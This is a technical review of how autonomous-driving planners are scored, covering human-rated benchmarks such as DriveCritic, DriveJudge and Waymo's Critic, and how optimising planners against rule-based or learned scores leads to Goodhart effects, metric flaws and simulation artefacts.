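Helou and colleagues, most of them at Motional, recruited 65 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. These annotators watched videos of a simulated car going through the same scenario in two ways and picked the more reasonable drive. Each had reported driving more than 20,000 miles in North America and had passed a test on easy pairs of drives. The dataset has 576 trajectories in 92 scenarios, which form 1,682 pairs. The annotators gave 40,560 answers, about 24 per pair.

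The researchers turned these answers into labels with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each trajectory a number through the same formula that T-REX uses to learn from rankings. In each pair, the trajectory with the higher number counts as the right answer.

They then measured how badly each trajectory broke 14 hand-written rules, such as avoiding collisions, leaving room for pedestrians and keeping to the speed limit, and compared several ways of combining the results. One was a rulebook, in which experts had ranked the rules by priority without seeing the ratings. It compares two trajectories by the most important rule each one broke, and takes into account how badly they broke it only if it was the same rule. The rulebook gave no answer for 118 pairs, so they used a small decision tree trained on the ratings for those.

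The other models learned entirely from the ratings. Logistic regression uses a weighted sum of the rule violations, a decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to them, and a random forest uses the most common prediction from many such trees. Helou and colleagues tested every model on scenarios they had left out of training.

| Model | All pairs | Pairs with agreement up to 0.2 | Pairs with agreement above 0.8 | Annotators who did better than the model |
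|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% | 61% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% | 71% |
| Rulebook with small tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% | 76% |
| Decision tree | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% | 77% |

The median annotator matched the labels on 84.1% of pairs, so even the random forest did slightly worse than a typical annotator. The rulebook was only about 4 percentage points behind the forest, and anyone can see from its rules why it ranked one drive above another. Most of the models' errors were on pairs that the annotators also disagreed about.

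The logistic regression result is the most relevant to fitted rewards, which are usually weighted sums of features. Logistic regression also uses the T-REX formula, with such a sum as the reward, and it agreed with raters 79% of the time with weights learned from ratings. The study did not test whether weights inferred from driving would do as well.

Pairwise accuracy also counts a trivial mistake and a terrible one equally. In one pair of videos, the car hits a pedestrian in one and a vehicle in the other. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred the collision with the vehicle. The rulebook ranked the pair the same way because its top rule protects pedestrians and cyclists, but logistic regression and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. This mistake barely affects their accuracy, but a tester should reject a score that makes it.

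The rulebook errs in the opposite way because a small violation of a higher-priority rule always outweighs a large violation of a lower-priority one. In another pair, the car either passes much too close to a vehicle on its right or strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators preferred the slight stray, but the rulebook ranks the close pass higher because it gives priority to staying on the correct side of the road. A sensible compromise would be to give avoiding collisions strict priority and use fitted weights for everything else.

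These results come from two small maps in sunny weather, without traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users didn't react to the car. The videos also didn't always show clearly whether a collision had happened.

### Judges that look at the scene

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. It might recognise from a camera image that a car has left its lane to pass a stopped lorry, which a fixed lane-keeping check can't do. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such a model to pick the better of two trajectories. The model's inputs are three camera views, a map showing both trajectories, the car's current motion, and NAVSIM's scores for progress and lane keeping.

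Song and colleagues built 5,730 pairs of paths from NAVSIM recordings, each with the human driver's path and an alternative from a fixed library. The pairs are of two types. In the first, one path keeps to its lane and the other makes more progress. In the second, both keep to their lane but the human makes less progress. They looked for scenes in which NAVSIM's second version was likely to misjudge the human driver, so its low accuracy on these pairs is weak evidence of how it does on ordinary driving.

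The paper's main author labelled all 1,166 test pairs alone, discarding any that were too ambiguous. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure agreement with anyone else. For the 4,564 training pairs, they assumed that the human's path was better in the first type and had GPT-5 choose in the second. GPT-5 matched the author's labels on test pairs 82% of the time when its instructions were based on the author's guidelines. With a more general prompt, it matched only 55% of all the test labels. The two figures may cover different pairs, but the gap suggests that the labels depend partly on guidelines that another rater might not share.

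Sun and colleagues describe the test labels differently, as written by GPT-4 and then verified by people. Their own judge, DriveJudge, doesn't choose between trajectories directly. A vision-language model decides which of seven NAVSIM checks make sense in the scene, and ordinary code calculates them. In simplified form,

score = Σ gₘ wₘ sₘ / Σ gₘ wₘ

where sₘ is the result of check m, wₘ is its weight, and gₘ is 1 if the model considers the check relevant and 0 if it doesn't. In the full version, the hard checks still multiply the total unless the model switches them off. A car that crosses into the opposite lane to get round a construction zone can then score 1.00. But if the model switches off a check by mistake, a real fault disappears from the score.

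To train DriveJudge, Sun and colleagues collected 33,577 two-second windows of human driving, again from recordings that the rule-based checks had marked down. Annotators judged the driving unreasonable in 15.3% of the windows. The researchers then trained the model further on DriveCritic's pairs. They also removed test pairs they considered ambiguous, which reduced the test set from 1,166 pairs to 862.

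| Method | Accuracy on 1,166 pairs | Accuracy on 862 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, version 2 | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| Always choosing the human's path | 78.2% | 70.5% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge | not tested | 82.8% |

The author preferred the human's path in 912 of the original 1,166 pairs, so always choosing that path would have matched the author's choices more often than DriveCritic did. DriveCritic's task is harder because its input doesn't identify the human's path, but a tester with the recording could have identified it by measuring displacement error and done slightly better than DriveCritic. DriveCritic's answer also changed in 18% of pairs when Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two trajectories.

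The improvement on the smaller set is harder to interpret because the filtering seems to have made the test easier. Always choosing the human's path is right for 608 of the remaining 862 pairs, compared with 912 of the original 1,166. Both the number of pairs and the number of right answers fell by 304, so unless some labels changed, the human's path was the right answer in every removed pair.

The author had preferred the slower human path in exactly 304 pairs of the second type. The filter therefore appears to have removed all of these pairs and kept those in which the faster path was better. This would explain why NAVSIM's accuracy rose so much although it got almost the same number of pairs right, about 483 before and 487 after. It would also mean that the second type of pair no longer tests whether a judge can recognise a good reason to drive slowly.

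Sun and colleagues filtered the training pairs too, so DriveJudge may have learned to favour the faster path. DriveJudge's smaller version scored 58.8% before training on these pairs and 80.6% afterwards.

Their other test avoids this problem. Annotators had labelled 1,083 windows as reasonable or unreasonable, and the researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen reasonable window scored higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one. This happened 79% of the time with DriveJudge, 58% with NAVSIM's second version and 49% with GPT-5.4 without extra training. This is better evidence that DriveJudge can recognise bad driving, although the choice of windows put NAVSIM's rule-based score at a disadvantage.

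Sun and colleagues used DriveJudge to compare eight planners on NAVSIM. It gave every planner a higher score than the rule-based method did, but ranked them in the same order except for one neighbouring pair, whose DriveJudge scores differed by 0.001. Both DriveCritic and DriveJudge use open-loop tests, so neither study shows how well these judges would score a car when traffic responds to it.

### The missing comparison

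Neither DriveCritic nor DriveJudge was compared with a reward learned by IRL. Reasonable Crowd comes closest because it uses a weighted sum of features, but it learned the weights from ratings rather than from human driving. So these studies don't show whether a reward fitted to human driving would agree with raters more often than hand-set weights do.

A tester could fill this gap by fitting a reward to NAVSIM's training recordings and scoring both trajectories in each DriveCritic test pair. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure, because IRL makes human paths probable and the human's path is usually the right answer. Accuracy on the 254 pairs in which the author preferred the alternative would be more informative. A reward that ranked most of these correctly, without losing much accuracy on the others, would be doing more than recognising human driving. Having several people relabel the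 pairs would also help, since the current labels reflect only one author's judgement.

### Scoring plans against rated paths

Waymo's benchmark for unusual driving situations includes human ratings. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe its 4,021 recorded segments, which show events such as a flock of birds on the road or a scooter falling in front of the car. They estimate that such events make up less than 0.03% of daily driving. At a chosen moment in a segment, expert raters score three possible 5-second trajectories from 0 to 10, and at least one must score above 6.

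The rater feedback score measures how closely a planner's trajectory matches trajectories that raters have scored. Song and colleagues explain that it depends on the nearest rated trajectory, so a planner can do well by matching any good option, even if the recorded driver did something else. Rule-based scores have trouble in such scenes because they need the positions of everything the car might hit, and they penalise a car for leaving the road to avoid an accident.

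The benchmark averages the score over eleven categories of scene, weighted equally. *NoRD* (2026) reports an average of 7.71 for one planner, with 8.31 on single-lane manoeuvres but 6.53 on Waymo's hand-picked difficult scenes. Two planners among the ten best published results listed in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) scored 7.84 and 7.856. A difference of 0.016 is hard to interpret. Song and colleagues point out that no public guide explains what separates a 7 from an 8.

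The bigger limitation for a tester is that the score only works where someone has already rated suitable trajectories. A good plan that resembles none of the three rated trajectories can score badly. In closed loop, the car soon reaches situations that the raters never saw. A fitted reward can score a plan without rated trajectories, but they would be a useful check on it. If the reward ranks the three trajectories in a scene differently from the raters, the tester can see which features cause the disagreement.

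### Raters who take part

In the studies above, raters judged a car without interacting with it. In *Assimilating human feedback from autonomous vehicle interaction in reinforcement learning models*, Fox and Ludvig (2024) had 124 students control a pedestrian in a simple computer game while a car drove across their path. After each of 50 trials, the students rated the safety of the car's speed, position and steering from −3 to +3.

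The car's reward had three hand-written terms, for speed, distance to its destination and smooth steering, and no part of it came from human driving. Fox and Ludvig trained versions of the car in advance with 125 variations of this reward, and each set of ratings determined which version the student encountered next.

The median rating rose from −1.33 to −0.66 over the first ten trials, which was still on the unsafe side of the scale. After each block of ten trials the car returned to its starting version, and from the third block onwards the ratings no longer improved significantly within a block. The students could tell good driving from bad, since they gave cars driven by the researchers a median rating of 1.67, but the difference was easy to see because the automated cars were only partly trained.

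Ratings of individual qualities, such as speed, were less reliable than the overall ratings. Students gave extreme ratings for speed mostly when the car wandered away from its destination or drove almost straight to it, regardless of how fast it was going. A tester who used these ratings to set the weight on speed would partly be measuring how directly the car drove to its destination. Fox and Ludvig also found no sign that students who rated the car as safe crossed more confidently.

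Driving alongside a car can reveal faults that are hard to see in a video. In *Interactive Driving Turing Test With Think-Aloud Protocol* (Tang, Zillmann and colleagues, 2026), 30 licensed drivers shared a simulated motorway with another car. A person controlled that car in some trials, and a hand-built driver model controlled it in others. The participants believed that a computer always controlled it, and they described its behaviour aloud as they drove.

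Participants rated the model as less realistic, less predictable and less safe than the human driver. When they sped up to stop the model from merging, it sometimes drove along the hard shoulder or vanished, and 15 participants commented on this. The fault appeared because a participant blocked the merge, so a video of an uncontested merge wouldn't have shown it. In another scenario, where the two cars had to swap lanes, 16 participants complained that the model cut them off sharply.

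Tang and colleagues were evaluating a model of simulated traffic, and their set-up caused some of the complaints, for example by having the model enter the slip road at high speed. But a tester could use the same arrangement with a car under test, then check whether a fitted reward gives low scores to the merges that the other drivers disliked. This would directly test the reward's weight on forcing others to brake.

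### Ratings or demonstrations?

Raters can reject things that drivers do. In the DriveJudge data, the annotators rejected 15.3% of the selected windows, including some in which drivers ran red lights or cut corners through the opposite lane. Fitting a reward to those recordings would mean treating the same acts as evidence of what people want. Raters can also judge crashes and near misses that nobody could safely demonstrate.

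However, raters don't experience the consequences of the driving they recommend. A driver who waits for a bigger gap arrives later, and one who follows too closely may get hurt. A rater loses nothing by asking for more caution, and may want more than any driver would accept.

If drivers weigh speed deficit at 4.8 and closeness at 4.1, as in the ten pooled drives, the car that tailgates in B and the car that hangs back in C both have a regret of about 1.1. If the same people put twice as much weight on closeness when they rate other people's driving, the regret becomes 3.1 for B and 0.3 for C. Basu and colleagues found a similar gap between how people drove and how they wanted to be driven.

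Raters also see only a few seconds of each drive. The windows in DriveJudge last 2 seconds, and the trajectories in DriveCritic and Waymo's dataset last 4 and 5. A clip this short can leave out the reason for a manoeuvre, such as when a driver closes up on a lorry before overtaking it. Helou and colleagues add that speed and comfort are hard to judge from a simulation. Drivers feel both directly, so their choices are probably better evidence of how much discomfort a faster trip is worth.

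Helou and colleagues suggest using both human driving data and people's ratings. For a test score, it seems sensible to start with weights fitted to the driving data, then use ratings to find where those weights give bad habits high scores. If raters consistently reject trajectories that score highly, the tester should find out whether the drivers had a bad habit or the raters missed something.

### What Waymo discloses about its Critic

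Waymo already uses a learned evaluator on a large scale. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system called the Critic, which searches driving logs for problems and assesses the quality of the driving. Large "teacher" models produce the assessments used to train "student" models small enough to run on huge numbers of miles. When the Critic flags poor driving on the road, Waymo generates better alternatives, trains its driving software on them, and uses the Critic again to check the result in simulation.

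Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the Critic covers safety, traffic law, how smoothly the car turns and how comfortably it brakes. The Critic examines millions of road miles a week and tens of billions in simulation. An abstract for a Waymo talk at the Embedded Vision Summit describes the Critic's role more narrowly, as measuring performance against safety requirements.

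In the 2026 post, Waymo argues that without a good Critic its driving software would risk "grading its own homework". But according to the 2025 post, the same underlying model powers the driving software, the simulator and the Critic. If that model fails to recognise some hazard, the software may drive badly around it and the Critic may fail to penalise the bad driving. Adapting the model separately for each task could reduce this risk, but Waymo gives no figures showing whether it does.

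The two posts also don't mention IRL or explain who or what supplied the original judgements of good driving, or how often the Critic's scores match human ratings. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) describes the first post as an attempt to build trust after incidents in which pets died. Outsiders would have a better reason to trust the Critic if Waymo published its pairwise accuracy on trajectories that several independent people had rated.

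## How optimisation and simulation can make the score misleading

When a score is used both to improve a car's driving and to test it, as Waymo's Critic is, training changes the driving being scored. The score can then become a poor test even if it agreed well with human raters at the start. Simulation can also make a score misleading without any training, by putting the car in situations the score's data never covered or by measuring something other than what the car did. Most of the evidence below comes from planners optimised for rule-based scores, and none of it comes from using a reward fitted to human driving as a test.

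### Picking the highest score also picks errors

Suppose that each trajectory's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. If a planner generates 100 candidates and drives the one with the highest score, it will score about 3.5 above average, but half of that will be error, because a candidate is more likely to come top if its error is favourable. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it.

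The problem gets worse if unusual trajectories have larger scoring errors. Suppose 90 of the candidates resemble recorded driving and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the other ten are unusual and have errors with a standard deviation of 3. True quality varies equally in both groups. On average, the best-scoring ordinary candidate then scores about 2.8, of which 2.2 is true quality. The best-scoring unusual candidate scores about 4.9, of which only 0.5 is true quality, and the planner will usually pick it.

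### What got worse as scores rose

In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) looked for side effects of optimisation in published planners. ReCogDrive (in two sizes), Qwen-Drive, NoRD and DiffusionDrive were first trained to copy human driving, and later versions were trained with reinforcement learning. GTRS-Dense switched from copying an expert to learning from scores, and TOAD adds a search for high-scoring trajectories to the planner DrivoR. ReCogDrive and NoRD used NAVSIM's PDM Score as their reward. Qwen-Drive's reward used different weights and added a term for staying near the human's path.

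Besides the scores, Zhu and colleagues measured whether the car drove in the correct direction, whether it stayed in its lane, and how much the planned path wiggled (heading jitter, in radians).

| Planner | PDM Score before and after | Change in NAVSIM version 2 score | Change in driving direction | Change in lane keeping | Change in heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | 0.863 → 0.905 | +0.019 | −0.013 | −0.058 | +1.19 |
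| ReCogDrive, large | 0.869 → 0.903 | +0.017 | −0.006 | −0.025 | +0.92 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | +0.019 | −0.001* | −0.012 | +0.07 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | +0.003* | −0.013 | −0.020 | +1.37 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | +0.097 | +0.017 | +0.014 | −0.22 |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.893 → 0.903 | +0.003* | −0.004 | −0.009 | +0.02* |
| DrivoR with TOAD | 0.948 → 0.949* | −0.003 | −0.004 | −0.008 | −0.14 |

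Changes marked with an asterisk did not pass the paper's statistical checks.

Lane keeping got worse in six of the seven comparisons. The PDM Score gives no weight to lane keeping or driving direction, so doing worse on either doesn't lower a planner's score. On version 2 of the score, which includes both, ReCogDrive improved about half as much and DiffusionDrive almost not at all. NoRD improved on nearly every measure, perhaps because it started from a much lower score. It also chooses from a fixed set of trajectories taken from human driving, which may have prevented it from choosing strange ones.

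Zhu and colleagues tested the omission by shifting planned paths sideways into oncoming lanes while keeping their speed the same. In 42 pairs of paths matched on everything the score measures, the wrong-way car drove an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic, and the average score differed by 0.00002.

Pass-or-fail checks also hide differences. Planners failed the comfort check in only 0.14% of evaluations, so it hardly distinguished between them. In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, several of DiffusionDrive's 800 candidates tied for the highest PDM Score, averaging about 147 per tie. The tied candidates' heading jitter ranged from 0.43 to 7.29 radians, but the score did not favour the smoother ones.

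Some of the side effects were small. On nuPlan, reinforcement learning raised the Plan-R1 planner's closed-loop score by 0.034 with replayed traffic and 0.067 with reactive traffic. The planner stayed on the road more often and produced steadier plans. Its peak forward jerk rose by 0.14 and 0.21 metres per second cubed respectively, which are small increases against a comfort limit of about 4.1.

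Even an improvement in a single term can mislead. NoRD's progress score rose by 0.091 although its plans became slower and shorter. The score rose mainly because a plan that fails a hard check gets zero for progress, and the share of plans that passed rose from 81.7% to 92.3%. Among the passing plans, the progress score barely changed.

### Planners that search for high scores

Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, describe how TOAD searches. It starts with the planner's chosen trajectory, expressed as a sequence of accelerations and turning rates, and generates 64 random variations. It keeps the best eight, generates new variations around them, and repeats this for five rounds with most planners. Each variation's value is

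predicted score − 0.5 × (distance from the original plan)² − 0.05 × discomfort

The predicted score comes from a neural network trained to imitate the rule-based score. The distance penalty keeps the search near trajectories for which the network's predictions are reliable. Without it, two planners each scored more than 4 points lower out of 100. Searching for longer didn't always help, since with one planner the rule-based score peaked after five rounds and then fell.

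TOAD raised DrivoR's score from 54.6 to 56.3 on NAVSIM's harder scenes when it used DrivoR's own scoring network. The same search lowered the score to 24.7 and 40.1 with two other scoring networks, which had learned to score a fixed list of trajectories. One of them had seemed adequate when it only re-ranked candidates from a planner that uses the same list. Its choices scored 40.3, compared with 40.9 for the planner's own. A test on fixed pairs of trajectories, like the pairwise accuracy tests with human raters, could also miss this weakness.

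Xu and colleagues then added two safeguards for the weaker networks. The search stopped early if the network's confidence in the best variations fell below 80% of its initial level, and the car used the new trajectory only if DrivoR's own network also scored it higher than the original. This brought the scores back to 54.2 and 54.8, which reversed nearly all of the drop but left almost no gain over the original planner.

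*CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains the generator itself to produce higher-scoring candidates. A network predicts the rule-based sub-scores of 64 candidates, and the generator learns to produce more like the best ones. To limit the effect of the network's errors, *CLOVER* takes the targets from a frozen copy of the generator, penalises large departures from that copy's candidates, and repeatedly retrains the scoring network on the true rule-based scores of new candidates. This raised the PDM Score from 93.7 to 94.5. The score fell below 10 when training did not alternate between the generator and the scoring network.

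They also prove that the scoring network doesn't have to be perfect. Let p be the share of all candidates that truly score highly, and q the share among those the network selects. If the generator moves a fraction α of the way towards the selected candidates, with an error of at most η, then

new share ≥ p + α(q − p) − η

In the data, 35% of all candidates had full marks, compared with 70% of those with a predicted score of at least 0.95. With α = 0.1, the share of full-mark candidates would rise by at least 3.4 percentage points minus η.

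But "truly" here means according to the rule-based score. On one term of NAVSIM's second version, which measures how consistent successive plans are, CLOVER scored 35.0, while a similar planner trained only to copy the human path scored 77.6. CLOVER's total was still slightly higher, at 89.3 against 88.7. Biasing its choices towards the other planner's path raised its consistency score to 75.5 and its total to 90.4.

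### What carries over to rewards learned from people

All these planners aimed for rule-based scores or for networks that imitate them, but fitted rewards can have the same omissions. A weighted sum with no feature for driving direction would also fail to penalise the wrong-way car, however many recordings it was fitted to.

Flat regions should cause less trouble with fitted rewards, because most of these rewards respond to small changes in jerk or distance. But many fitted rewards have no upper limit. NAVSIM caps its progress term, whereas a planner optimised for a reward with a positive weight on speed might break the speed limit unless another feature prevented it.

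A reward network fitted to human choices will probably also fail in the ways other learned scoring networks do. It is trained only on the human's path and one generator's alternatives, much as the networks that failed under TOAD were trained only on a fixed list. It may be harder to correct than a network that predicts a rule-based score, which CLOVER can correct by calculating the true score of any new candidate. There is no such calculation for what drivers want from a new trajectory, so correcting a fitted reward would require new demonstrations or ratings.

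### Using a different reward for the test

In the example with 100 candidates, the planner's choice is about 1.8 better than average but scores 3.5 better on the reward used to choose it. On a second reward with independent errors, it would score about 1.8 better, which is correct. If the two rewards' errors had a correlation of 0.8, it would score about 3.2 better on the second. A separate test reward therefore helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the reward used to choose.

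Refitting the same features to the other half of the recordings changes little, because both fits share the same omissions. Data from other drivers and places would reduce the effect of local habits and tracking errors. Features chosen by people who did not design the training reward could cover what it omits. Human raters could catch habits that most drivers share, such as following too closely. The two NAVSIM scores are only partly separate because the second version keeps the first's collision, progress and time-to-collision terms.

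Developers can also optimise for a test reward without training on it. If they try 100 versions of a planner and release the one with the best test score, they select for the test's errors, just as a planner does when it picks the best of 100 candidates. The tester should limit how often developers see the results and replace the test reward from time to time. Each replacement means paying for more data and ratings, and scores from before and after it won't be directly comparable.

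### States that no driver demonstrated

A car that has never trained on the reward can still reach states where its score is unreliable. In closed-loop simulation, a small steering error can put the car in a position that no recorded driver was ever in, where the reward function must extrapolate.

The weights from the ten pooled drives, 4.8 for speed deficit and 4.1 for closeness, show how misleading the score can be. With closeness measured as exp(−headway), a car following at a tenth of a second at its desired speed scores the same as one following at one second but driving 46% below its desired speed. The second car is only slow, but the first would crash if the car ahead braked. If no recorded driver followed that closely, the fit would have had no data to correct this trade-off.

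### Traffic that does not react

Replaying recorded traffic can reverse a fitted reward's ranking of manoeuvres. In the merging example, the considerate drivers' reward ranks waiting above going first, because going first forces the driver behind to brake. If the other cars replay their recorded movements, they don't brake in response to the merging car. The forced-braking feature is then zero for every manoeuvre, so going first has no regret and waiting has a regret of 1 for the delay. Simulating cars that react avoids this, but how much they brake depends on the model that controls them.

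Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared NAVSIM, which replays traffic, with Bench2Drive, where traffic reacts. They gathered published results for 15 planners, of which eight had complete results on both benchmarks. The rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. With d as the difference between a planner's two ranks, the calculation is

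1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 8) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.90

For displacement error, measured on seven planners, the correlation with the closed-loop score was −0.36, which could easily be chance.

The PDM Score therefore seems to separate weak planners from strong ones, but it is less useful for choosing between strong ones. Among the five planners with the highest PDM Scores, the correlation is only 0.60, and Wang and colleagues note that a planner's Bench2Drive score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

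SafeDrive changed rank the most, from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to its caution, because Bench2Drive can penalise slow driving, but their own figures don't support this explanation well. The two planners that overtook SafeDrive in the ranking had made less progress on NAVSIM, and the scoring protocol behind these results reports slow driving separately. SafeDrive also beat both of them on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, so changing the weights of the NAVSIM metrics could not have produced the closed-loop order on Bench2Drive.

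Among the individual terms, progress had the highest correlation with the closed-loop score, at 0.83. The correlation for avoiding at-fault collisions was only 0.45, but all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that term. They differed too little for the low correlation to show that collisions matter less.

### Plans that the car never drives

A correlation across planners also doesn't show that raising one planner's score will improve its closed-loop driving. Zhu and colleagues tested this in 288 scenes, using a simulator that updates the camera images and lets the planner replan every half-second. In one version, a tracking controller steered a simulated car along the plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator placed the car directly at its planned position.

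| Planner | Change in score after optimisation, tracking controller | Change in score after optimisation, playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | +0.218 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive, large | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |
| DrivoR with TOAD | +0.073 | +0.093 |

Optimisation improved the results of three of the five planners with the controller but worsened them with playback. For Qwen-Drive, reinforcement learning cut the number of scenes in which the car left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but raised it from 26 to 111 with playback. In an earlier set of playback runs, most of Qwen-Drive's plans slowed the car between half a second and one second ahead. But in 196 of 287 scenes, every new plan set a higher speed than the previous plan had for the same moment, so new plans kept replacing the planned slowdown.

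The reversal shows that these planners' improvement depended on how the simulator carried out their plans, so a tester should simulate the controller that the real car uses. It doesn't show that the planners would drive worse on a road after optimisation, because playback lets the car jump to a planned position, which a real car can't do, and is therefore less realistic than the controller.

The tester should also score the path the car drove, not the plan. After reinforcement learning, the smaller ReCogDrive's average peak acceleration rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared in its plans, but only from 0.88 to 1.20 in the simulated driving. A comfort score based on the plans would therefore drop far more than one based on the driving. HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator with photorealistic scenes, defines comfort and time to collision for planned trajectories. *TerraTransfer* (Xiong,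 Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates both from the path driven instead, because its system chooses one action at a time and has no plan to score. A fair comparison between such a system and others must use the same calculation for all of them.

### A comfort score that rewarded standing still

Closed-loop scores can also be faulty. Bench2Drive took its comfort check, which covers acceleration, jerk and turning, from nuPlan. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) found that Bench2Drive's version used the wrong sampling rate, smoothed the data over too short a period, confused degrees with radians, and tested the turning rate instead of how fast that rate was changing. As a result, moving cars almost always failed the check.

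The check also split each drive into one-second segments and reported the share that were comfortable. A segment always counts as comfortable if the car stands still throughout. Across eight driving models, comfort scores had a correlation of 0.97 with the share of time spent stationary. UniAD and VAD, the two models with the lowest driving scores, had the highest comfort scores and stood still nearly half the time.

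Fixing the calculation reduced the correlation to 0.66. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided each route into 100 segments of equal distance instead of into seconds, so that a stationary car no longer added comfortable segments, and the correlation fell to 0.06. VAD dropped from first to fifth for comfort, and SimLingo from third to last. Better driving had also appeared less comfortable under the old score, with a correlation of −0.73 between comfort and driving score. With the new comfort score, they found no clear relationship between the two among models that drove at similar speeds, although eight models are too few to rule one out.

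A fitted reward could go wrong in the same way if a tester moved it to another simulator without checking how that simulator measures jerk. A penalty on speed deficit would discourage standing still, but a comfort subtotal reported on its own would still favour a stationary car.

They found another fault in how Bench2Drive steers. Its default controller sometimes discards the model's steering and steers towards a point on the route instead. In some scenarios it does this for more than half of the frames. On ten test routes, turning this off cut UniAD's driving score from 53.4 to 19.8 but left VAD's almost unchanged, at 52.5. A simple program that used no sensor data, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the route point scored 48.6. No reward function can correct for this, because the controller, not the model, produced some of the recorded driving.

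### Safeguards and what they cost

The first safeguard is to flag driving that is far from the demonstrations. If f is the list of features for a stretch of driving, and μ and Σ are the average and covariance matrix of those features in the demonstrations, a common measure of distance is

distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

The Mahalanobis distance accounts for how features vary together. Suppose that slow drivers in the recordings usually keep well back, so that speed deficit and closeness have a correlation of −0.8. A car whose speed deficit is two standard deviations above average and whose closeness is two below has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. If its closeness is instead two standard deviations above average, the distance is 6.3, even though neither feature is more unusual on its own.

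Someone has to choose the threshold and review the flagged drives. The tester can't leave those drives out of the score, because that would remove the worst results of a car that drives strangely whenever it is in trouble. The measure also can't flag a danger that no feature describes, such as a cyclist the reward doesn't account for.

Testers can also score each drive with several fitted rewards and report the disagreement. In the sampler example, the two sets of weights give the same regret for driving B but not for driving C, so the tester should report the result for C as a range. Bayesian sampling gives a range for only one set of features, so the tester should also vary the features, samplers and drivers. This takes little computing, but collecting new data and choosing features carefully take more effort. Even then, the rewards can agree and still be wrong if they all leave out the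 same thing.

Hard safety checks should stay outside the reward, so that good progress can't make up for a dangerous act. For Zhu and colleagues' wrong-way paths, giving driving direction a weight of 2 in the PDM Score would lower the wrong-way car's score by 0.16 relative to its partner's. A weight of 5 would lower it by 0.28, and a hard check would lower it by 0.80. But people have to write each check and its exceptions, such as letting a car cross the line to pass a stopped lorry. A planner can also learn to stay just inside a limit, so the tester should report whether the car passed and by how much.

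Finally, the tester can repeat a sample of the scenarios with a real car on a test track. This is slow and expensive, and the dangerous scenarios need dummy vehicles and pedestrians that don't react as people would. If the simulator is badly wrong in 10% of scenarios, 20 randomly chosen repeats have an 88% chance of including at least one. If it is badly wrong in 1%, the chance is 18%. It makes sense to choose some repeats at random and others where the fitted rewards disagree or where optimisation raised the score most. For each repeat, the tester should compare the measured braking, gaps and path with the simulation before comparing the scores, because two different drives can receive the same score.
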